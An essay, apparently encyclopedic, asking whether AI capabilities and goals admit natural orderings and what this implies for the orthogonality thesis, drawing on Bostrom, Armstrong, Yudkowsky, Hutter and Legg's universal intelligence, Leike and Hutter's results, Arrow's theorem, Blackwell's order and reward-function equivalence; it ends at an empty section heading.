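# Do capabilities and goals have a natural ordering? What the answer means for the orthogonality thesis

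## The orthogonality thesis and what an ordering is

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the core claim of the orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any ultimate goal, including one that people would find pointless or monstrous. An agent is a person, a program, or anything else that acts to bring about some results rather than others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

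The orthogonality thesis matters mostly as a premise in the argument that AI could end the human species. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct the usual version of this argument and find that it starts from two claims. The first is that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human intellect, is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, without which someone could reply that such an intelligent machine would surely see what is worth doing and do it.

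Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often support it by claiming that capabilities have a natural ordering and goals do not. If one chess program beats another in nearly every game, it is the stronger program whatever the spectators prefer. Goals, on this view, can be ranked only by a standard that someone supplies. Filling the universe with paperclips is a terrible goal by human standards, and Bostrom calls such goals "bizarre by our lights". Testing whether capabilities and goals really differ in this way requires careful definitions of both the thesis and an ordering.

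### Bostrom's statement and his caveats

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else. His examples of final goals an artificial agent could have are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating decimal places of pi for ever, and maximising the number of paperclips.

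Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a logically possible artificial agent. He then states the thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that this means more or less any level of intelligence could in principle accompany more or less any final goal.

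He attached exceptions from the start and called them "weak constraints". A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory. A motivation may also have to play a working part in an agent's decisions before it counts as the agent's own, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. These two constraints rule out the corner of the graph where intelligence is low and goals are elaborate, but they don't affect the region of high intelligence, which is the one people worry about. The third exception is different in kind. An agent that can modify itself and urgently wishes to be stupid can exist, but it might not stay intelligent for long.

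Bostrom reworded the passage for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) sets the two texts side by side: the word "weak" has gone, and so has the clause about axes from the thesis itself, though the two axes survive in the paragraph leading up to it. The essay goes on to argue that the exceptions defeat the thesis, because vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given agent to grasp and vast numbers of others undermine themselves. Against "any goal" that would be a fair hit. Bostrom wrote "more or less any", and the essay ends by granting him that goals could vary far more among possible minds than human intuition suggests. The older wording has in any case stayed in circulation. Müller and Cannon quote it, and so does the philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*

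### Armstrong's restriction and Yudkowsky's two forms

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis but first concedes that, "taken literally", it is false, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent might want to be much less efficient, or to prove the Gödel statement (a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove) of a more intelligent version of itself. Armstrong excludes all such goals, along with goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that the agent needs twenty years to look up each time. His restricted thesis is that, within those limits, high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

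Armstrong claims less than the axis picture does in two ways. First, he claims only that certain combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that an agent could change in one while the other stayed fixed. Second, he leaves out the lower levels of intelligence, on the ground that one can always make an agent stupider, so only the claim about high intelligence needs defending. His version therefore requires only a way to tell high intelligence from the rest, not a full scale of intelligence.

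In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. Suppose aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip. People would not find it especially hard to estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield, or to search for a plan with a high yield. The weak form is that, since these questions are tractable, some possible agent makes paperclips without payment because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that an agent that wants a result for its own sake can bring it about at least as well as a paid agent could.

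Some goals are impossible for any agent, and Yudkowsky does not count these against the thesis. For example, no payment would enable people to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A handicap that came from wanting the goal would count against the thesis, for example if an unpaid paperclip maker had to be poor at reflecting on itself to avoid noticing how pointless its work was, or if it had special trouble building successors that kept its goal. Yudkowsky also stresses that the thesis is a claim about "at least one possible agent", so it can be true even if a particular design suits some goals badly. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about functions of its own sensory input, would not easily take on the goal of making large diamonds in the outside world.

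### Possible, buildable, likely

The orthogonality thesis can mean that a highly intelligent agent with a bizarre goal is possible, that people could build one, or that one is likely to arise. The third claim implies the first, but not vice versa.

Bostrom's claim is about possibility. In a footnote he warns that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligence. Armstrong distinguishes a version of the thesis about what can exist in theory from one about what we could build. He argues directly for the first and admits that his results do not prove the second. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer version of Yudkowsky's page, calls the claim about building "value loadability". This is the claim that at least one feasible method of building an advanced agent lets people choose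 its utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers.

Most of the disagreement is about likelihood, often between people who agree about possibility. Dung points out that someone who thinks a superintelligence would very likely have good goals does not, strictly speaking, contradict the thesis, only its spirit. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explicitly concedes "logical orthogonality", the claim that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds. It disputes "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such a goal is a plausible outcome of real training, competition and self-modification.

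Other critics are less careful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis as a claim about what an agent could pursue "in theory", then objects that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is value-laden. Even if that is true of evolved minds, it rules out a paperclip maximizer only if evolution, or something very like it, is the only way to produce intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, rejects the "practical version" of the thesis because, he says, anyone who accepted it could not see education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. His objection concerns a tendency, and even a strong tendency leaves exceptions possible.

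Defenders of the thesis have left room for confusion between what is possible and what is likely. Armstrong's fallback position is that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He means this as a weaker claim about what people could build, but a reader can easily take it as a claim about how likely different goals are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously. There is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, so training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular.

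### Kinds of ordering

In mathematics, an order is a relation like "at least as great as". It is a partial order if it meets three conditions. Every item is at least as great as itself. If *a* is at least as great as *b*, and *b* is at least as great as *c*, then *a* is at least as great as *c*. If *a* and *b* are each at least as great as the other, they are the same item. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Ancestry, for example, places a grandmother above her grandson but doesn't rank two cousins. In a total order, any two items can be compared, like dates on a calendar.

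Different people can have the same height, so ordering people by height produces ties. The usual remedy is to group the people who tie and order the groups. A "level of intelligence" would be such a group, containing all the agents that are equally intelligent.

When items face several tests, one dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Suppose Anna scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in history, Ben 60 and 75, and Clara 90 and 50. Anna dominates Ben, but neither Anna nor Clara dominates the other, so dominance gives only a partial order of the three. A school can force a total order by averaging the scores, but the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, Anna beats Clara by 75 to 70. If mathematics counts for three quarters of the mark, Clara wins by 80 to 72.5. Anna stays ahead of Ben with any positive weights.

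A natural ordering depends only on the things being ranked, so nobody has to choose a purpose, a weighting or a standard to produce it. Siblings have a natural ordering by age, but blood groups don't have one, even though we can list them alphabetically. An alphabetical list is a total order, and we could make one for goals too, so the dispute is about whether any ordering of goals is natural.

Capability is harder to order than the chess example suggests. Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that does any task at least as well as an average human, which is close to dominance over the average human. He defines a superhuman AI as one that exceeds the best human in "all (or almost all) tasks", so someone has to decide which tasks can be left out. For tasks with no clear scale, such as making the world's best artwork, he would expect most people to rank the AI's work among the very best,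 so ordering capability on these tasks also depends on an evaluator.

### A goal is a ranking, and a ranking of goals is something else

A goal orders outcomes. The goal of maximising paperclips, for example, ranks every outcome by the number of paperclips in it. If the only outcomes are a world of paperclips, a world of forests and a world of cities, there are six ways to rank them without ties. Each ranking is a simple goal and a total order of the outcomes, but none of this puts any of the six goals above another. Ranking the goals themselves would require a separate basis.

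Yudkowsky uses separate symbols for three orderings. The first ranks outcomes by what people mean by "better", the second ranks them by how many paperclips they produce, and the third ranks such orderings by how justified they are. A paperclip maximiser calculates only with the paperclip ordering, so its behaviour doesn't show which ordering is better justified. That behaviour is compatible with human values being objectively better justified.

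Müller and Cannon confuse having no ranking with being tied in one. From Bostrom's remark about bizarre goals, they conclude not only that the goals of intelligent agents may differ widely but also that "any goal is as good as any other". The second conclusion requires a ranking in which all goals tie. Blood groups, for example, have no ranking, but it doesn't follow that they are equally good.

### What the thesis needs

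According to the orthogonality thesis, for nearly every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal, there is a possible agent that has both. A clothes shop makes a similar claim if it says it stocks every shirt in every size and colour. Sizes have an order, and colours may have one too, by wavelength for instance, but the order of the colours doesn't affect whether the shop's claim is true. Likewise, the truth of the thesis doesn't depend on how goals are ordered.

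The same goes for Bostrom's graph. If someone shuffled the goals along their axis, every point that had a possible agent would still have one. The thesis requires a set of distinct goals, but not an order on them. Müller and Cannon doubt in passing that either goals or intelligence can lie along a single dimension. That seems right as a criticism of the graph, but for goals it doesn't weaken the thesis. The goal axis can still mislead, because axes have a direction. Readers will start to wonder whether the points slope upwards, with better goals going to cleverer agents, and a slope makes no sense until somebody has ranked the goals.

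The orthogonality thesis needs an ordering of intelligence, but only to keep its point. The bare claim about pairs would survive if the levels of intelligence were shuffled, but the thesis interests people because of what it implies about *high* intelligence, and Armstrong's version includes the word "high". Yudkowsky's strong form needs less, because it compares a paid agent and an unpaid one at the same task, and success at one task is easy to rank. A general scale is needed again when the two agents have different goals. On the Arbital page, the researcher Paul Christiano asks what "arbitrarily powerful" means, and Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources. Such a percentage presupposes a common measure across agents that want different things.

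The asymmetry between capabilities and goals can fail on either side. Capability may lack a natural ordering, because most pairs of systems are like Anna and Clara, and somebody has to choose the weights. "Any level of intelligence" would then mean any level on a scale that someone had picked. The defence would lose the contrast it relies on, although one could restate the thesis in terms of whole profiles of abilities. Or goals may turn out to have a natural ordering. That alone would not refute the possibility claim. Shirts can be ordered by both size and price, and a shop can still stock a small, expensive one. To refute the claim, one would have to show that there are goals no highly intelligent agent could have. A natural ordering of goals would matter much more for claims about likelihood, because "cleverer agents tend to have better goals" would then have a meaning that did not depend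 on who ranked the goals.

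## Mathematical results on ranking agents by capability

A natural ordering of capability would have to rank agents the same way regardless of what anyone wanted them for. The simplest test is a table of scores. Suppose three agents each attempt three tasks, and each attempt is scored out of ten.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
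| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |

As with the exam marks of Anna, Ben and Clara, A dominates B, but the order of A and C depends on the weights. If tasks 1 and 2 have equal weight, C ranks above A when task 3 has more than two thirds of the total weight.

An average also depends on the marking scale. If the examiner marks task 3 out of 100, A's score on it becomes 70 and C's becomes 100, so with equal weights C now wins by 35 to 29. Changing the scale doesn't affect dominance, which depends only on which of two scores is higher. But dominance gets rarer as the number of tasks grows. If the scores of two agents were random and independent, with no ties, one agent would dominate the other a quarter of the time on three tasks and one time in 512 on ten. Real scores are far from independent, as later evidence from AI benchmarks shows, so dominance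 is more common in practice than these figures suggest.

### Hutter's order relation

Mathematicians have extended the comparison from three tasks to every task that a computer could set. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models an agent and its environment as taking turns. In each cycle, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's complete rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far, and a good policy collects a lot of reward.

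Because the agent does not know which environment it is in, Hutter considers every environment that a program could simulate on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count more. A policy's expected reward is the weighted average of its reward across all the environments that fit the history so far.

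Hutter then defines his intelligence order relation. Policy *p* is at least as intelligent as policy *q* if, at every cycle and after every possible history, the expected future reward of *p* is at least as high as that of *q*. This is dominance again, with histories in place of tasks. If *p* has higher expected future reward after some histories and *q* after others, the relation does not rank them. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, ranks at least as high as every other agent because it is defined to maximise expected reward after every history.

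Hutter called the relation free of any parameters except the horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards count. Even within one environment, which of two agents is better at the task can depend on the horizon chosen. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first agent leads by 90 to 36 in total reward. They are level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

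### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter derived a numerical score from the order relation. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all computable environments in which total reward can never exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal Turing machine. The weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)). The cap on total reward removes the need for a separate horizon, since each environment includes its own balance between early and late rewards.

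The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

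The score gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers the previous step does better still, since it can handle an environment that gives reward only when the agent alternates between two actions. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents, it is usually hard to establish which of two has the higher score.

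There are two objections to the weighting. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, observes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They say that they know of no serious foundation for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real, and that people differ enormously over what "simple" means.

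Universal intelligence also depends on what the agent wants, which makes it awkward to use in stating the orthogonality thesis. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that a version of AIXI that seeks as little reward as possible gets the lowest possible score, and that scoring this low is just as hard as getting the highest score. This agent predicts and plans as well as AIXI does. A brilliant paperclip maximiser with no interest in reward would also score badly, except where reward helped it make paperclips. So the score tracks Bostrom's sense of intelligence only among agents that pursue reward.

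### Changing the machine changes the ranking

The weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. For some purposes the choice hardly matters. One machine can run another's programs using a translator program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by at most a constant, the length of the translator. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the limit on its number of errors also changes by a constant. Hutter therefore described AIXI's dependence on the machine as slight.

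But the constant appears in an exponent, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. An agent that acts can also lose all future reward through one mistake, whereas a forecaster can continue after one. Leike and Hutter used these facts to show that the choice of machine can reverse the ranking.

Their construction starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. On a suitably chosen machine, this environment has a very short program and so outweighs everything else. Every other computable environment keeps some positive weight, so the weights still meet the formal definition.

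Suppose the threatening environment has 99% of the weight. An agent that disobeys can then expect at most 0.01 of the maximum reward, so a version of AIXI with these weights will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It will also never discover whether the threat is real, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations while it obeys. Leike and Hutter call such a set of weights a "dogmatic prior".

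An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can imitate a terrible policy, so its universal intelligence score on the original scale can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. An ordinary AIXI can also score this low on a different scale, one that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

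Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Requiring a natural machine is an obvious repair, but nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for naturalness. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who searched for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another. No such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but somebody has to choose the reference machine. Requiring short translators is also a weak filter. Ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on a dogmatic machine whose threat keeps the agent obedient whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. A translator in the other direction need only be slightly longer than a description of the ordinary machine and the policy, and "do nothing" has a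 short description.

### Dominance over all environments

Since the weights cause the trouble, one could try to rank policies by dominance across all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter had presented AIXI's Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

To prove this, suppose that policy *q* dominates policy *p*. The two policies must then take different actions after some history. We can construct an environment that reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes *p*'s action and no reward if it takes any other. Policy *p* does better than *q* in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that *q* dominates *p*. Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". Similarly, if we added a fourth task to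 the table on which B scores 10 and A scores 0, A would no longer dominate B, even though A is better at every other task.

No policy therefore dominates any other across all computable environments. A buddy environment needs only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a ranking can also fail because every method ties. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search a finite set of options for good ones without checking any option twice. All such algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible assignment of values to the options is weighted equally.

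An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box may or may not hold a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens box 1 and then box 2. Another opens box 1, then opens box 2 if box 1 held a prize and box 3 if it didn't. If all eight arrangements count equally, the contents of box 1 don't help predict the contents of the others, so each searcher finds an average of one prize in two boxes, and no other rule for choosing boxes does better.

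The theorem depends on uniform averaging, which is a strong assumption because it gives almost all the weight to arrangements with no pattern to learn. The searcher that reacts to box 1 has an advantage if prizes tend to sit in neighbouring boxes and a disadvantage if they tend to be spaced apart. The theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because its weights favour environments with patterns, but those weights depend on the choice of machine.

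### Environments as voters

Alexander avoids numerical weights by treating the comparison of two agents as an election. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. The size of the win doesn't matter, so a lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001, and the problem of the marking scale doesn't arise. Alexander defends this by arguing that every environment has an otherwise identical copy in which all rewards are 10,000 times larger.

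Simple majority voting across tasks does not always produce a consistent ranking of agents. Suppose A scores (3, 1, 2) on three tasks, B scores (2, 3, 1) and C scores (1, 2, 3). A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Majority voting therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is a cycle. Alexander notes that many practical methods for comparing agents have the same defect.

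The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose finitely many voters rank at least three candidates, and a rule combines their rankings into one. It seems reasonable to require that the combined ranking put *x* above *y* if every voter does, and that its order of *x* and *y* depend only on how the voters rank those two. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, the only rules that meet both conditions are dictatorships, where the result always follows the same voter.

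A dictatorship, in which one environment determines the whole ranking, would be a poor test of intelligence. Alexander shows that for any agent and any one environment, another agent earns the same reward by reciting a fixed list of actions and ignoring everything it observes. He also admits a possible loophole in applying Arrow's theorem here. Environments' votes in different elections constrain one another in complicated ways, so other solutions might exist, though he expects them to be hard to find.

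With infinitely many voters, dictatorship is no longer the only option. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that the rules that meet Arrow's two conditions then correspond to ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a collection of sets of voters, called winning blocs, with four properties: the empty set never wins, any set that contains a winning bloc also wins, the overlap of two winning blocs wins, and for every set of voters, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

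The overlap condition rules out cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C throughout their overlap. That overlap is also a winning bloc, so A ranks above C. In the three-task example, the blocs are tasks 1 and 3 and tasks 1 and 2, which overlap only in task 1. If that overlap has to be a winning bloc, task 1 alone decides the ranking, which makes it a dictator. With infinitely many environments, winning blocs can keep overlapping without their overlaps narrowing to a single environment.

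Ultrafilters without a dictator exist, but logicians have proved, in a precise sense, that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence is impossible to define. All the winning blocs in such an ultrafilter are infinite, so A could beat B in all of the finitely many environments that anyone will ever run and still rank below B.

Alexander's method gives a total order of agents, with ties, once someone has picked an ultrafilter and a list of environments. Different picks can give different orders, and he accepts that these may measure different types of intelligence. The choice can hide ordinary preferences, such as aversion to risk. For example, one agent might stop acting once it has collected a total reward of 1, while another version of it carries on. Alexander says that in environments where heavy losses can come later, which agent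 is more intelligent depends on how averse to risk we are.

### Blackwell's order

In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that supports a natural ordering of information, which is one ingredient of capability. A source of information, such as a medical test or a weather forecast, gives signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. In Blackwell's sense, one source is at least as good as another if every decision-maker could do at least as well with it, whatever their prior beliefs, options and utility function.

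Blackwell showed that a single test can compare two sources for all of the infinitely many possible decision-makers. Source S is at least as good as source T for every decision-maker exactly when someone could produce T's signals by adding noise to S's signals, without looking at the world again. Statisticians then call T a garbling of S.

If a signal correctly reports which of two states is true 90% of the time, flipping it at random a quarter of the time makes it 70% accurate. The new signal is right when the original was right and wasn't flipped, or was wrong and was flipped, which has probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Whatever its goals, no agent has reason to prefer the 70% signal, because an agent with the 90% signal could produce the 70% one from it.

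Other pairs have no ranking. Suppose half the mushrooms in a wood are poisonous. One test flags every poisonous mushroom but also half of the edible ones. A second test never flags an edible mushroom but catches only half of the poisonous ones. Both are right 75% of the time. A forager who wants dinner should choose the first test, because any mushroom it doesn't flag is safe to eat. A toxicologist who needs pure samples of poison should choose the second, because anything it flags is poisonous. Neither test is a garbling of the other, so which is better depends on the goal.

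When Blackwell's order can rank two sources, the ranking meets the definition of a natural ordering, since nobody has to pick a purpose or a set of weights. This is possible because the decision-maker knows what the options are and what each would yield in each state. In Leike and Hutter's proof, by contrast, a buddy environment can give an agent low reward for a choice whose consequences the agent could not have foreseen.

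The order ranks sources of information, not agents, and an agent with excellent information can still reason badly. It also assumes a single decision-maker. In a game against others, a player can end up worse off with better information if the other players know about it and change their behaviour.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) defines a comparable relation between whole agents. These agents take no actions and only derive truths. One "totally endorses" another if it knows a program that lists everything the other knows, and knows that the other is truthful. Alexander measures intelligence on his own scale of ordinals (numbers that continue counting past infinity) and proves that the endorsing agent always has a higher level than the one it endorses. He grants that true intelligence probably isn't a total ordering. But his proof that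 there can be no endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next holds whether or not one accepts his scale.

Blackwell's order and total endorsement both rank one item above another because the higher item gives access to what the lower one offers. Someone with the 90% signal can generate the 70% signal from it, and the endorsing agent can run the program that lists the other agent's knowledge. This suggests that a more general natural ordering of capability could also be based on access. If one system can, with few extra resources, reproduce anything another system does, and can tell when doing so would help, then it is at least as useful for any goal.

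### Does the actual world restore an ordering?

The negative results rely on strange environments that nobody lives in, such as one that gives full reward for one arbitrary action and no reward ever again after any other. A natural reply is that the actual world restricts the set of environments in a way the theorems do not, and that within this restricted set some agents are better than others.

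The reply works against the no-free-lunch theorems. The actual world has regularities, so averaging uniformly over every possible arrangement is the wrong test. Restricting the environments also restores some general results about agents. Hutter expects a universal policy to do nearly as well as an informed one when the agent's actions do not affect what happens next, as in forecasting. Leike and Hutter exempt certain environments in which no mistake is permanent. In those environments, an AIXI-like agent that looks ever further ahead comes to perform as well as possible, whatever weights it began with.

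In the actual world, though, some mistakes are permanent. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the agent's first action decides whether it receives full reward forever or nothing forever. The right action in one is wrong in the other, so no agent can do well in both. People face milder versions of this problem whenever they act without enough information and cannot undo the result. Buddy environments can be fairly simple, so excluding complicated environments doesn't rule them all out. One needs evidence that the actual world isn't like them.

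The main difficulty is then drawing the boundary. Dominitz and Manski treat intelligence as, broadly, the ability to specify a realistic set of possible states of the world. If the set is too small, some options will wrongly appear dominated, and if it is too large, some dominated options will wrongly appear worth considering. In the score table, for example, leaving out task 3 makes A dominate C, and adding a task rigged in B's favour stops A from dominating B. Dominitz and Manski admit that asking for a "realistic" set only moves the vagueness from one word to another.

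Counting only what actually happens might remove the vagueness, but it would also count luck as capability. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". Players who say yes get the money, so anyone intelligent soon settles on yes. The players don't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who fails to notice the pattern might say no and live, without being more intelligent than the others. Capability depends partly on what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Alexander gives the example of a world chess champion trapped on the sinking *Titanic*, who will never play again but arguably hasn't become less intelligent.

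Even if everyone agreed on which environments are realistic, that would not settle how to rank A against C. All three tasks in the table could be ordinary real-world tasks, with A better at two and C better at the third, but that would not determine how much each task matters. The tasks could be weighted by how often they come up, but that varies with who is using the agent and what for. Feedback from reality during training also favours some abilities over others. This is relevant to claims about which agents are likely to arise, but it does not provide a common scale for comparing agents in different situations.

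Decision theory has no agreed way to close this gap. According to Dominitz and Manski, nearly everyone agrees that dominated options should be discarded, but there is no single best rule for choosing among the rest. One rule is to maximise a weighted average, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, and this can favour C. Another is to choose the option with the best worst case, which favours A, whose lowest score is 7 against C's 2. A third is to minimise the largest shortfall from the best available score. This also favours A, which falls at most 3 points short, while C falls 7 short. Dominitz and Manski add that in decision theory none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others.

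Capability is therefore partially ordered in the actual world. The order is strongest for pairs such as A and B, where one system does better on every task that anyone considers realistic. A paperclip maximiser and a human philanthropist choosing between A and B as a tool would both pick A. They could choose differently between A and C without either making a mistake.

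## Mathematical results on the space of goals

Capability has a partial order because some systems are more useful than others for every purpose. To look for a similar order among goals, one first has to decide when two goals are different, since people can write the same goal in infinitely many ways.

### When two functions express the same goal

Two utility functions express the same goal if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other, because an agent would make the same choices with either. Suppose an agent gives a utility of 0 to a world of forests, 4 to a world of cities and 10 to a world of paperclips. If it can have either cities for certain or an even chance of forests or paperclips, it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5. Doubling every utility and adding 3 gives 3, 11 and 23. The gamble now has an expected utility of 13, against 11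 for cities, so the agent still takes it. Every other choice stays the same too, because all the expected utilities double and then rise by 3.

Other changes alter the goal even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. Taking the square roots of the original utilities gives 0, 2 and about 3.2. The three worlds still rank in the same order, but the gamble now has an expected utility of about 1.6, compared with 2 for cities, so the agent prefers cities. A utility function fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

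Goals can't be ranked by how much utility they yield, because utilities can be rescaled. If a paperclip maximiser reaches a utility of 1,000 and a philanthropist reaches 10, we can't conclude that the maximiser is doing better. Multiplying the philanthropist's utilities by a million would reverse the comparison without changing anything the philanthropist does.

AI researchers usually write the goals of agents that act step by step as reward functions. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*.

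Reward functions have another redundancy called potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Suppose a robot in a hall can reach its charger through the kitchen or the garden. The discount γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for the hall, 5 for the kitchen, 1 for the garden and 0 for the charger. Through the kitchen, shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 on the first step and −5 on the second, which comes to 2.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −2 after discounting. Through the garden, it adds −1.1 and then −1, which also comes to −2. Both routes lose the potential of the starting state, so shaping cannot change which route is better.

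Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two reward functions equivalent if rescaling by a positive number and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent functions have the same optimal policies whatever state the agent starts in and whatever effects its actions have. Having the same optimal policies in a single environment is a much weaker condition. In one of their examples, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

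*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by rescaling, by shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states in a way that leaves the expected reward unchanged. For example, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails is equivalent to a reward of 1 for either result if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first function gives an average reward of 1.4, so the two are no longer equivalent. Whether two reward functions express the same goal can therefore depend on the environment.

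### Which goals belong in the space

No utility function can represent circular preferences, such as preferring forests to cities, cities to paperclips, and paperclips to forests. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* (2016), the mathematician Anton Geraschenko questioned what the orthogonality thesis claims by asking whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have such preferences, or could aim to maximise phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists wrongly believed burning released. The thesis is a tautology if "goal space" means the goals that powerful agents can have. If it means the goals that our present understanding of intelligence does not rule out, he thought the thesis unlikely to be true, because future theorems may rule out more. He compared arguing for the thesis from the vast number of possible minds to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations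 because there are so many integers.

Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relies on the thesis still works if goal space contains only non-circular preferences, since that space would still contain a paperclip maximiser. That answers the point about circularity, but Geraschenko's wider demand that defenders specify the space before making claims about it is reasonable. The set of all utility functions over a stated list of outcomes meets this demand, and mathematicians know a good deal about its structure. But this definition doesn't settle what happens to an agent's goal when the agent learns that its list of outcomes was wrong.

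### Measuring the distance between goals

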